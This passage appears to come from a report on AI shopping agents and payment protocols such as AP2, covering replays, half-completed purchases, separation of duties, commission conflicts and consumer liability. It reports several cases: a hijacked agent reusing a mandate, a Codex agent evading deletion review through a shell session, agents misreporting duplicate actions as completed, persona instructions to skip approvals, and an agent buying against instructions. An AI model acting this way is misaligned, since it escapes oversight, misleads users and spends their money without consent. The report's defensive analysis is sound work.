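| Wallet, card network or payment processor | May reject overlapping mandates or cancel earlier payment tokens |
| Airline | No general duty to check for earlier use |

This division of labour is odd because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes a hijacked or malicious shopping agent that approves several orders with one mandate. AP2's main safeguard is an instruction to the "non-deterministic portion" of that same agent, the language model. AP2 requires that the model be unable to tamper with the receipts, but the model could still ignore them.

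AP2's *Implementation Considerations* offers a better safeguard, because the signing tool described earlier could refuse to sign for EA218 while EA214 was unresolved. This would protect against a hijacked model, but not against a dishonest agent provider, which controls the tool. The receipt rules in AP2's *Agent Authorization* have the same limitation, because the agent narrows its own mandate after a successful purchase.

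The airline can catch some repeat purchases. A closed mandate names one signed order, so an airline that keeps a record of completed orders will notice if the same one is submitted again. It won't notice that two different orders came from the same open mandate unless it checks, and if the traveller has allowed two airlines, neither can see the other's sale. Her wallet is better able to catch these repeats because it has to release a payment token for each sale.

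If an AP2 mandate allows monthly purchases or sets a total budget, whoever checks it must keep track of earlier use. Adding a total budget of 500 euros to the traveller's mandate would make the wallet refuse a second 480-euro payment but still allow two 200-euro flights. A limit of one purchase should rule out the second flight, but AP2 requires the limit to be "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". If "current occurrences" means only earlier purchases, a limit of one would allow a second purchase.

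Aviv and colleagues list as a security requirement that the companies checking mandates accept each closed mandate only once. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal and not an adopted standard, covers signed approvals in general. It similarly places the check at the executing component, where an online data store records each use in one indivisible step.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues built such a store for an earlier version of AP2. Each mandate contains a one-time code, which their verifier accepts only once. In simulations it blocked every replay, while a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates blocked none. Their verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions per second.

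But their verifier marks the code as used before the payment happens. If the system crashes between these two steps, the verifier will reject an honest retry as an attack, and the traveller gets no ticket. CapLease's "prepared" state avoids this by letting the same purchase resume. Checking for reused codes also can't detect a fresh mandate that has a new code but relies on an approval the agent has already used.

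The code also has to check a payment token and redeem it as one indivisible step. Louck found a gap between the two in AP2's sample code, so two requests that arrived together could both pass the check.

### Money without a ticket, or a ticket without money

A purchase can also fail in the middle, because the payment and the ticket usually sit in different systems. AP2 reflects this by using two receipts. The payment processor signs one for the payment, and the airline signs one for the order:

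| Payment receipt | Order receipt | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The purchase is complete |
| Success | Error | The traveller has paid but has no ticket |
| Error | Success | The traveller has a ticket but hasn't paid |
| Error | Error | Nothing happened, and the agent may try again |
| Either one missing | Either one missing | Nobody should assume success or failure |

AP2 defines only "success" and "error" as results, so a missing receipt is the only sign that the outcome is uncertain. Its receipts can show that the traveller paid for an order that failed, but AP2 has no procedure for getting her a ticket or a refund and leaves that to others.

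The order of the steps determines who bears the risk if the system stops halfway:

| Order of steps | Situation after a failure in the middle | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the money, then issue the ticket | Paid, no ticket | Traveller |
| Issue the ticket, then collect the money | Ticket, no payment | Airline |
| Reserve the money, issue the ticket, then collect | Ticket, with 480 euros on hold | Airline, once the hold lapses |

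For a card payment, it is usually best to reserve the money before issuing the ticket. The traveller doesn't pay if the ticket isn't issued, and the airline knows that the money is available. Mohammadkhani and colleagues' stablecoin protocol uses the same order. This isn't possible with an instant bank transfer, because under AP2 the customer's side sends the money first and the airline then confirms that it has arrived. If the airline then can't issue the ticket, it has to refund the money.

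### Finishing or reversing a half-completed purchase

One way to handle such purchases is a saga, which divides a long process into steps that each finish separately and gives each step a compensating transaction that counteracts it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

| Step | Compensating transaction |
|---|---|
| Hold the seat | Release the seat |
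| Reserve 480 euros on the card | Release the 480 euros |
| Issue the ticket | Void or refund the ticket, if the rules allow it |
| Collect 480 euros | Refund the money |

If the airline can't issue the ticket, the software releases the money and then the seat, and the traveller loses only time. If the last step, collecting the money, fails, it makes more sense to retry it with the same key than to reverse the whole purchase. The traveller wanted the flight, the money is on hold, and cancelling an Economy Light ticket after the grace period may destroy most of its value. To avoid such cancellations, a designer should put the steps most likely to fail before the ticket is issued.

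Compensation can go wrong in the same ways as the original purchase. If the reply to a refund request gets lost and the software sends the request again, the airline might refund the traveller twice. The refund therefore needs its own key, which stays the same on every retry. It can't be the charge's key, because a service that follows Stripe's rules would reject a key reused with different details.

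The software can also compensate too early. Suppose the request to issue the ticket times out, so the software releases the money. If the request was only delayed, the airline then issues a ticket that nobody has paid for. The software must find out what happened before it reverses anything, either by repeating the request with the same key or by asking the airline for the status of that key.

Even a successful compensation may not undo every effect of an error. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer still paid twice for a while. For a traveller near her credit limit, an extra charge of 480 euros could cause another payment to fail.

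### Comparing the records afterwards

Some failures go unnoticed at the time, so companies also need reconciliation, which means comparing their records and resolving any differences. The comparison has to look beyond whether a booking exists. Mansoor and colleagues warn that a record can exist while still missing required fields, and an airline reservation without a ticket is a good example. A complete purchase requires

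reservation confirmed ∧ ticket issued ∧ exactly one payment of 480 euros

Mansoor and colleagues let such a check return "true", "false" or "unknown", since a new booking may take a few minutes to appear.

AP2's receipts make the matching fairly simple. Each contains the hash of its mandate, so software can follow the links from a payment through the two mandates to its order. If it finds a payment without an order, it can request either the ticket from the airline or a refund. If it finds an order without a payment, it can retry the collection or void the ticket while that is still possible.

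Matching orders to payments is difficult because different parties hold the records. AP2 lists who may supply them as evidence. The airline can provide the order receipt, and the wallet, card network and payment processor can provide the payment receipt. Only the shopping agent can provide both, unless one company plays several roles. An airline can still reconcile its own sales, because it normally learns from its payment processor whether it was paid. But a traveller's agent may not notice a problem. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in most of them it mentioned no uncertainty.

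Reconciliation also needs a record of the approval. Two payments of 480 euros to the same airline could be a mistake, or the traveller could have bought a second ticket for her sister. If both payments refer to the same approval for one purchase, the airline knows it owes her a refund.

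## If one platform does both jobs, is the separation real?

Separation inside one platform can protect the traveller from a faulty or hijacked agent if the executing component refuses every unapproved purchase and the agent has no other way to buy. It does little to protect her from the platform itself, because a company that controls both components can approve a purchase she never wanted and carry it out. To prevent that, an outside party must control something the purchase depends on, such as the key that signs her approval.

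### The case for combining the roles and the case against

AP2 allows one company to play several or all of its five roles if it takes on the duties of each. Suppose Example Air supplies the shopping agent, shows the confirmation screen, stores the traveller's card, sells the ticket and processes the payment. It must still verify both mandates itself. On this view the checks matter more than who makes them, and platforms have practical reasons to combine the jobs, such as knowing which seats are left. But AP2 has no rule for a company whose interest in one role conflicts with its duty in another.

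Das (2026), in *Execution Finality for Agentic AI*, makes the opposing case. If the same component gathers the evidence for an action and validates the action, one break-in or programming error can both produce false evidence and cause the action that relies on it to be approved. For example, a component that wrongly records "she approved 620 euros" will later check a 620-euro purchase against that record and find a match.

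Das's document is an individual internet draft from August 2026, not a standard. It reports no tests, and it lists related patent applications, so Das may have a commercial interest in the design. The warning doesn't depend on any of this, since it follows from one component checking its own work.

AP2's rule is about companies and the warning is about components, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Das proposes having two isolated parts of the system confirm each action, and one company could run both. But the draft offers no protection if an attacker takes over every protected part at once, and a dishonest owner would control them all from the start.

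### Counting who has to take part

AuthorityLens, the measure that Chen and colleagues illustrated with three imaginary banks, makes the question more precise. For each outcome, it identifies the groups of participants that can bring the outcome about but could not do so if any member were removed. At the bank whose case handler can pay clients directly, the only such group is {handler}, so one person holds the authority. At the bank that requires a reviewer, it is {handler, reviewer}, so clients can still be compensated, but only if both take part.

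Chen and colleagues then calculate two figures for a whole system. The first is the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about. The second is the smallest number of participants needed for each possible outcome, averaged across those outcomes, so a value of 1 means that one participant is always enough. They applied both to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

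| Product and mode | Possible outcomes, out of 599 | Average number of participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, either approval mode | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with an AI reviewer | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with an AI reviewer | 552 | 1.993 |

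The names of the modes were a poor guide to what they did. OpenCode's Plan mode stopped the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool but left it the command line, which it could use to make the same changes. Plan mode therefore allowed exactly the same outcomes as Build mode, and each outcome needed only one participant. Gemini's Plan mode also removed the command line, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

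A reviewer could also have the power to act alone. In one of Codex's approval modes, an AI reviewer takes the user's place. It had to agree to 279 outcomes, but it could also bring about 134 outcomes by itself. This is like a bank's payment reviewer also being able to make payments without anyone else's approval.

The measure describes what is possible, not how likely it is. It also counts every reviewer as a separate participant, even one who is careless or depends on the others. This matters for a combined platform. If Example Air's authorising and executing components have separate keys, issuing a ticket takes two components but only one company. A single hijacked component can't complete the purchase, but the airline can still complete it on its own.

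### What separation inside one company requires

The authorising and executing components each need their own credentials and signing key, and no program or employee should be able to use both sets. Das suggests separate hardware, separate running copies of the software, separate keys or some equivalent, so that an attacker who breaks into one component can't forge the other's evidence. If both components run under one cloud account and the same administrator can read both keys, anyone who steals that administrator's login can approve a purchase and execute it.

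The executing component must refuse any purchase that lacks a valid authorisation, and it must determine independently what it is about to do. In Das's design, it reads the recipient, amount and other details from the pending request and compares them with the approval. For the traveller's flight, it would read the fare from the pending charge to her card. If it relied on a summary from the authorising component, it would not catch an error in that summary.

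Fatmi is inconsistent about whether the executor must check permissions itself. One passage in the Faramesh paper makes this check optional, provided that the system issues narrow credentials only after approval. Another requires executors to reject any request without a valid permission. The stricter version is safer because it still works if somebody fails to remove an old credential.

The agent must also have no route around the check. Chen and colleagues found such a route in Codex, which sends certain deletion commands for review. The agent could open a permitted command-line session and send the deletion through that, and Codex didn't check it again. A sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach, still blocked deletions outside the project folder. Inside the folder, the agent could delete files without review. Chen and colleagues reported the bypass privately to OpenAI in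 September 2026, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has confirmed it.

An airline's other routes might include a call-centre screen or a tool for reissuing tickets. Das requires operators to close such routes or put the same check on each. If an old system can't make the check, a gateway in front of it can, but only if the old system can't be reached any other way.

Finally, neither component should be able to alter the records alone. In Faramesh, each record of a decision contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old record breaks every later link. Fatmi acknowledges that this makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it. Somebody who controls the entire log can also hide a change by recalculating the hashes that follow, unless another party has kept a copy of the originals. Each component can therefore store the latest hash from the other's log. An employee with access to only one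 log then can't change old records unnoticed, but a company that controls both logs still can.

Faramesh's log also records only decisions. It can show that the system approved a 480-euro flight, but not whether the airline issued the ticket or charged 480 euros, so the executing component needs to keep its own receipts.

### Three designs at different stages

Faramesh, Provable Authority and persona–execution separation all put a boundary between an agent and its actions, but they are not equally well tested.

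| Design | What it separates | Status | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatmi's Faramesh | The agent's proposal, the decision and the action | Built as a prototype and tested on one computer | Misuse by privileged staff; executors that ignore decisions |
| Provable Authority | The agent's proposal, the organisation's permission and the payment | Specified, with no test results | Collusion; a break-in at the company that issues permissions |
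| Persona–execution separation | The agent's instructions and tone from its recorded work | Built and tested in a pilot, then tested again in a second setting | Persuading someone to approve a harmful task |

Faramesh comes closest to the separation an airline would need, and its executor blocked every listed attempt to bypass it. It also failed safely, denying or postponing the action in all 200 tests in which the decision process timed out or was switched off. But Fatmi assumes that executors obey decisions, and explicitly says the design does not protect against privileged staff. Faramesh can also run inside the same process as the agent. Fatmi says the guarantees are the same there, but they then depend on the host computer being secure, which is a lot to assume if the agent might be hijacked.

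In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol from their company, ChainIT. In their example, a finance director lets an agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to 5,000 dollars at a time and 25,000 dollars a month. The agent can pay a routine 3,800-dollar invoice without asking anyone. If it proposes paying 50,000 dollars to a new supplier, the director and a second person must both approve that exact payment. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't raise the agent's limit.

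ChainIT then issues a credential that works once and expires within seconds or minutes. The adapter, the software that connects to the bank or card network, hashes the actual payment instruction and compares the result with the approved hash. If somebody has changed the supplier's bank account since the approvals, the hashes differ and the payment stops. The agent can propose payments but never has final authority to make them.

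Either ChainIT's own payment service or a partner can run the adapter. If ChainIT runs it, the same company issues the permission and enforces it, although the customer still decides who may approve what. Blackburn and colleagues list collusion between approvers and a break-in at ChainIT's credential-issuing systems among the remaining risks. Using a partner's adapter would help against such a break-in only if the partner checked something that ChainIT couldn't forge, such as the approvers' own signatures.

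*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a different separation, between an agent's persona (its instructions, tone and self-presentation) and its work. Companies often edit the persona but need the work to remain traceable. Xi therefore put the two in separate domains with a controlled connection between them, and built this into a pilot platform for financial firms. Xi calls the design a governance pattern, not a security architecture.

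In the pilot, five changes to the persona, including an instruction to skip approvals, never caused the platform to repeat an approval or invalidate a record. In a second experiment, with coding agents running on five models, the steps of the work stayed the same in all 25 rounds with a changed persona. Xi acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the isolated persona had no way to reach those steps. When Xi deliberately connected the persona to the work, an instruction to skip the test step changed the steps in all 25 rounds, which shows that the isolation had prevented the change.

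In an older version of the finance platform, the persona hadn't affected the work either, but only because nobody had connected the two. When Xi added a connection, the persona changed what the agent produced in every round tested, although the sequence of tools and the approvals stayed the same. A platform can thus pass a separation test by luck and fail it after the next update. Xi's tests also showed that separating two domains didn't by itself make an approval single-use. Because of a bug, since fixed, the platform could accept the same approval twice if two copies arrived together.

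### Protection from the agent and protection from the platform

If a hijacked agent requests a 620-euro flight, Example Air's authorising component can refuse it because the traveller's limit is 500 euros. The airline can own that component without weakening this check, as long as the agent can't change the limit or reach the ticketing system another way. Internal separation works well here because the airline and the traveller both want to stop the hijacker.

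Now suppose the airline itself wants to charge her for a flight she never approved. AP2 lets an agent provider sign for the user, so an airline that is also the agent provider can sign a false mandate, verify it, charge the card and issue matching receipts. AP2's dispute procedure recalculates the hash of the order and checks that the receipts refer to the right mandates. The false records will pass because the airline made them consistent with each other, so these checks can expose a careless forgery but can't establish that the traveller consented.

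An outside party can close this gap in several ways:

| What the platform might do | What would stop or expose it |
|---|---|
| Invent an approval | A signature made with a key on the traveller's own device, checked by an outside wallet |
| Charge more than she allowed | An outside wallet that checks her limit before it releases a payment token |
| Rewrite its records after a complaint | Copies of the mandates and receipts held by her wallet or the card network |
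| Recommend the flight that pays it most | A comparison by someone who earns nothing from her choice |

An outside company helps only with the facts it checks. The card issuer is independent of the airline but doesn't see the traveller's limit, so it may approve a 620-euro charge that her wallet would refuse. The wallet can't detect an unwanted extra such as the 15-euro seat.

### A platform that earns commission

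A platform that earns commission on the purchases it approves doesn't need to forge anything to act against the traveller's interests. Imagine a travel platform that supplies her agent, approves its purchases and issues the tickets. It finds two direct flights on the right day, with similar times and conditions:

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the traveller | 450 euros | 495 euros |
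| Commission to the platform | 5 euros | 30 euros |

If the agent chooses flight B, the platform earns 25 euros more and the traveller pays 45 euros more. The authorising component correctly checks that 495 euros is within her limit, and the executing component correctly checks that the authorisation is valid. Separate keys, sealed logs and a perfect gate would not prevent this, and even an independent wallet would approve the payment.

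The traveller can object if she sees both flights and both commissions before she approves, but that depends on the platform showing her flight A. She could also ask for "the cheapest direct flight", a condition that someone can check against a list of fares. The list would need to come from a source other than the platform, because the platform could leave flight A off. An agent from another company could make the comparison, provided it doesn't earn a similar commission.

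Commission can also affect how strictly the platform checks a doubtful purchase. Suppose the platform isn't sure whether the traveller meant to allow a flight with an overnight stop. Let q be the probability that the purchase is wrong, k the commission if it is right, and L the platform's loss if it is wrong and has to be reversed. Approving it makes money on average when

(1 − q)k > qL, or q < k ÷ (k + L)

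With a commission of 30 euros and a loss of 120 euros, the platform gains by approving any purchase with less than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the loss were 570 euros, the threshold would fall to 5%. The traveller would probably want the platform to ask her well before the risk reaches 20%, especially if the ticket is non-refundable.

A platform's losses from a wrong purchase include complaints and lost customers as well as refunds, so earning commission doesn't prove that it approves purchases carelessly. Its losses also depend on who is legally responsible for the wrong purchase. But the traveller can't see how the platform estimates q, and the platform gives up its commission whenever it refuses a purchase.

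Internal separation can reduce this conflict a little. The platform could keep commission data away from the authorising component and avoid rewarding the team that runs that component for completed sales. Exact rules, such as a 500-euro limit, help more because the platform doesn't have to interpret them, as it would a request for "a reasonable connection". When a question needs judgement and the answer would earn the platform money, a rule could require the platform to ask the traveller.

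Hiring an outside company to approve purchases won't remove the conflict if that company also earns a percentage of each sale. It would count as a second participant under Chen and colleagues' measure, but it would have the same reason as the platform to say yes. A fixed fee for each check, whatever the decision, would give it less reason to favour the sale, although it might still fear losing the platform's business if it refused too often. A checker that the traveller chooses and pays would avoid that problem too.

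## Who answers for a wrong purchase?

The seller will usually bear the loss if it charges too much, issues an extra ticket by mistake or takes the money without issuing a ticket. If the agent buys the wrong flight but stays within the limits the traveller set, the traveller will often have to pay for it and then try to recover the cost from the company that runs the agent. Payment law has detailed rules for disputes between a customer and her bank, but it largely leaves her disputes with the agent company to general contract law.

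### Four ways the 500-euro flight can go wrong

Suppose the traveller asks for a flight on 12 March for at most 500 euros and pays by credit card. The permission she approves specifies the airline, one ticket and the price limit, but not the date.

The table compares two arrangements. In both, Example Air charges the card and issues the ticket. In the first, Example Air also runs the agent and approves the purchase. In the second, a separate agent provider does so.

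| Failure | Example Air does both jobs | Agent provider authorises, Example Air executes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a 480-euro flight on 13 March | The traveller at first, with a good claim against Example Air | The traveller at first, with an uncertain claim against the agent provider |
| The charge is 620 euros | Example Air | Example Air if it charged more than the approved price; the agent provider if it approved 620 euros |
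| Example Air issues two tickets | Example Air | Example Air if it processed one order twice; the agent provider if it sent two orders |
| Example Air takes the money but issues no ticket | Example Air | Example Air |

Example Air is the merchant of record in both arrangements. The answers apply general rules on payments and contracts, so a court could decide some of these cases differently. They show who should bear the loss in the end, but the traveller may be out of pocket until that is settled.

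### The wrong date

If the ticket for 13 March is an Economy Light fare, moving it to 12 March costs 100 euros plus any difference in fare. The traveller loses that amount if she notices in time, and could lose the full 480 euros if she doesn't.

A buyer can't escape a contract just because she never looked at the booking her AI agent made. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law on electronic contracts. Under West Virginia's version (*§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*), electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

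Under section 10 of the model law, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. This would help a traveller who typed 13 instead of 12 on a website with no confirmation page, but it is poorly suited to a mistake that the software made by itself.

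Who runs the agent matters more. The traveller has a good claim against Example Air only if the airline runs the agent, because she then told the seller she wanted 12 March and it sold her 13 March. If another company runs the agent, she told only her own agent, and Example Air correctly filled a clear order for 13 March. Even when the airline runs the agent, her claim is much weaker if she approved a final screen showing 13 March.

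Otherwise she has to turn to the agent provider. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, published in June 2026, calls such disputes the main legal risk in agent payments because the payment statutes don't resolve them. The outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows every instruction when booking a connecting flight but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable connection was an implied condition, and the provider could reply that the user never asked for one. Our traveller has a stronger case because she did give the date. But she has to prove that she gave it using a chat stored by the agent provider, whose terms may limit what she can recover.

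### A charge above the limit

Now suppose Example Air charges the card 620 euros. The traveller may want to report an unauthorised charge to her bank. If a thief had used her card, Regulation Z, the US federal rule on consumer credit, would limit her liability to 50 dollars, and she would owe nothing if the thief had used only the card number online (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, with official commentary).

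A cardholder who lets an AI agent buy things has given it permission to use the card. Under Regulation Z, a use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority is authority that the cardholder's own conduct leads others to believe in. The court in *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (1995) noted that the 50-dollar limit on a cardholder's liability doesn't cover charges made with any of these kinds of authority.

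Under the commentary, a cardholder who gives her card to a family member or coworker is liable if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the card issuer that the person may no longer use it. For debit cards and other electronic transfers, the commentary on Regulation E makes her "fully liable" in the same situation (CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*). According to the eCFR, the Federal Reserve's version of the rule defined an unauthorised transfer in the same words in July 2026.

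An AI agent isn't a person, but Regulation E defines "person" to include organisations, so the agent provider could be the person that exceeded its authority. Goodwin regards this question as largely settled. In its view, a user who gives her payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible to her bank for the resulting transactions, unless she has told the bank that she withdrew permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

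A payment token limited to 500 euros gives access to much less than a card does. If a charge of 620 euros somehow went through, the traveller could argue that she never gave anyone access to the other 120 euros. Both regulations also treat a payment as unauthorised if somebody obtained the card or other means of access from the consumer through fraud, but it's unclear whether hijacking an agent by planting misleading text on a web page would count.

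Even if the bank can hold her to the charge, she can still claim against the company that caused it. If Example Air did both jobs, it knew her limit and charged more, so it should bear the loss. If a separate company provided the agent, liability depends on which company got the price wrong. If the provider approved 480 euros and Example Air charged 620, the airline is at fault. If the provider mistakenly approved 620, the airline had no reason to refuse, since AP2 is designed to keep the traveller's limit from it.

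### Consent and refunds in Europe

A traveller with a European card has somewhat different rights. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, still applies in late 2026. It treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. If she didn't consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. A record that somebody used her card doesn't necessarily prove that she consented.

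PSD2 also gives payers a refund right that could help when a payment exceeds their spending limit. It covers card payments that the merchant initiates after the payer has agreed without knowing the exact amount. The payer can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. A traveller who set a limit of 500 euros could hardly have expected to pay 620. But the bank might answer that her agent accepted the exact fare for her, so the outcome depends on whether information the agent had counts as known to her.

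A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, it still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication. The Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports in *Ue* that the regulation's provisions will begin to apply between 18 and 21 months after publication. The traveller therefore can't rely on them before 2028.

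The regulation keeps the bank's duty to refund unauthorised payments but lets the bank defer a refund for up to 15 business days in some cases, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that a payment will count as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it, and the payment provider will be liable for the full amount. That should help a traveller if an attacker takes over her agent and changes the payment, but it doesn't obviously help her if an agent that nobody has tampered with misreads her limit.

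### Two tickets for one trip

US credit card rules are more helpful when the traveller gets two tickets. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, another part of Regulation Z, billing errors include charges for goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. One of the examples is delivery of the wrong quantity.

The traveller can dispute the second charge as follows:

1. She writes to the card issuer within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the charge. She doesn't have to complain to the airline first.
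2. The issuer acknowledges her letter within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute.
3. The issuer investigates and resolves the dispute within two billing cycles, and in any case within 90 days. Until then, she needn't pay the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue.
4. If the issuer finds an error, it credits her account. After the deadline it can't generally take the credit back, even if new evidence supports the airline.

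Disputing the second charge works well if Example Air processed one order twice. But if a separate agent provider sent two orders, each with its own identifier and a valid approval, Example Air delivered the quantity it was asked for. It could reasonably contest the dispute, and the provider should bear the loss for having used one permission twice. The customer can't tell which happened from the two charges on her card statement. When Example Air both sends and fulfils the orders, she doesn't need to know, because the mistake was the airline's either way.

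### Money taken and no ticket

The traveller's case is strongest when Example Air has her money and she has no ticket. She can report a billing error, since the airline hasn't delivered what it sold. Regulation Z also lets her raise against the card issuer most claims that she has against the merchant, and withhold payment while the dispute continues. This second right has several conditions:

- She must have tried in good faith to settle the matter with the airline.
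- The purchase must exceed 50 dollars.
- It must have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, subject to some exceptions. State or other applicable law decides where an online purchase took place.
- She can claim only up to the amount that she still owes for the purchase.

If she pays off her card immediately, she may therefore lose this right, though she can still report a billing error. She has only 60 days to do so, which is a problem for flights booked far ahead. If the agent tells her in April that it has bought a ticket for the following March, she may learn only at the airport that the ticket doesn't exist. By then, she would have to rely on the card network's own dispute rules, some of which set time limits that run from the expected date of travel.

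The US rule that makes the merchant of record refund passengers for cancelled flights doesn't directly cover any of the four failures, but it could still help a traveller whose unwanted flight happens to be cancelled. If Example Air cancels the 13 March flight, she can decline to travel and get her money back from the airline in both arrangements, even though the ticket was non-refundable.

Paying by bank transfer can leave her much worse off, because an instant transfer gives her no chargeback and she depends on the airline's willingness to refund her. Businesses in the United States face a further risk under the state laws that govern commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. Goodwin explains that if a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to bear the payment even if nobody authorised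 it. A company therefore takes a larger risk by giving its agent the means to pass that procedure than by giving it a card.

### Chargebacks and the card networks' rules

When a card issuer credits a customer, it usually passes the loss on. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, published by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in October 2025, the issuer reimburses the cardholder and then uses a chargeback to recover the money from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. The merchant can defend itself by showing that the cardholder authorised the payment and that it was properly authenticated. This is harder when the cardholder took no part in the checkout.

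Merchants therefore have reason to worry about customers who merely regret what their agents bought. Goodwin expects some of them to claim that the seller failed to deliver a flight as agreed when they just dislike the flight. Goodwin also states that the issuer must credit the customer after a reasonable investigation, which slightly overstates the rule. The CFPB's text requires a credit if the investigation finds an error or if the issuer fails to follow the procedure. Even so, each dispute takes up the merchant's time, and a merchant with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its payment processor.

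Visa and Mastercard have issued new rules or guidance for agent purchases. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a company that lets users order through AI agents to:

- register with the network
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce controls that match what the user allowed
- keep records of the details of each transaction

An agent provider that complies with the network's rules will probably avoid its fines, but customers can still sue the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding the permission they gave. Goodwin describes no network rule that makes a particular company pay when an agent picks the wrong date. Companies can assign that liability in their contracts. A large airline might make the agent provider cover any losses from disputed purchases, but a small hotel will seldom have the bargaining power to do so.

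Court decisions offer little guidance so far. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied agency law, which determines when one party's acts bind another, to autonomous AI systems. Goodwin's June 2026 analysis cites no ruling on a purchase that exceeded an AI agent's permission. Neither firm reports a court or regulator decision on the networks' new rules. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns access to a website, so even a final judgment wouldn't establish who pays for a wrong ticket.

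### What AP2's records can prove

According to AP2's description of its first version, 0.1, a card network, wallet company or government agency would decide a dispute over a wrong purchase much as it does today, but with signed mandates as additional evidence. A table meant to show "how liability could be allocated" lists common problems and the evidence for each, but not who should pay. The accompanying text describes it as "not a binding contract of any kind".

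The table fits our four failures only in part:

| Failure | Closest scenario in version 0.1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March instead of 12 March | None, unless she approved the final booking or her signed limits included the date | The signed booking or limits, if they mention the date |
| 620 euros instead of 500 | The agent's purchase breaks the user's signed limits | The limits compared with the purchase |
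| Two tickets | None | None listed |
| Money taken, no ticket | The merchant doesn't deliver | Proof of the order and payment, with no proof of delivery |

The wrong date fits neither scenario because the traveller didn't approve the final booking or sign a limit that ruled it out. Version 0.1 partly addressed this by allowing the user's signed instructions to include a plain-language account of what the agent thought she wanted. If that account mentioned 12 March, she would have good evidence of the mistake.

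The first version also set out the principle that the user, the merchant or the card issuer should be accountable in the vast majority of cases, and an AI agent only if one of its crucial decisions was wrong. This list leaves out the agent provider, the company our traveller would most want to pursue over the wrong date. Choosing the wrong day is arguably a crucial decision, but software can't pay compensation, so somebody would still have to decide which company should.

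Version 0.2 has no such table. It defines five checks that an investigator must make before relying on the records, as AP2 sets out:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate in the same way as the airline should have, including any limits on what the agent could buy.
2. Recalculate the hash of the airline's signed order.
3. Confirm that the order receipt refers to this Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate in the same way as the payment processor should have, using the hash of the order.
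5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this Payment Mandate.

If all five checks succeed, the investigator can use the mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw. But the checks will also succeed for the flight on 13 March, because the permission contained no date. Stone (2026) makes this point about agent transactions in general in *ADRP*, a company's draft proposal for resolving disputes. A valid set of cryptographic proofs shows what an agent did, but not that it did what the user asked.

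The five checks could even miss the 620-euro charge. The fourth check confirms that the payment belongs to this order, which repeats the payment processor's duty. The wallet and the card network are responsible for comparing the payment with the traveller's spending limit, but the dispute procedure doesn't mention that comparison. A careful investigator would make it anyway, but a program that followed only the five steps might not.

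Buying two tickets instead of one can also pass a check of the records, because each order may have a valid set and the duplicate shows only when somebody compares them. If both orders rely on the same permission for one ticket, the agent provider used it twice. If there is one order but two charges, the airline or its payment processor is at fault. A missing ticket is easier to prove, because no successful order receipt matches the payment receipt.

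An investigator must also be able to get the records. The companies on the payment side don't hold the order records, so a card issuer judging a dispute may not have the order. AP2 suggests an automatic way to request it, using the identifier that links the payment to the order, but leaves this for a later version. Version 0.2 also doesn't specify how to resolve disputes, how long companies must keep records or how anyone retrieves them. If a traveller books a flight eleven months ahead, a company could delete the evidence before she knows she needs it.

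### Accurate records that don't match

Sometimes a dispute can't be settled even though every company has kept good records. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, republished by Fortune in August 2026, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

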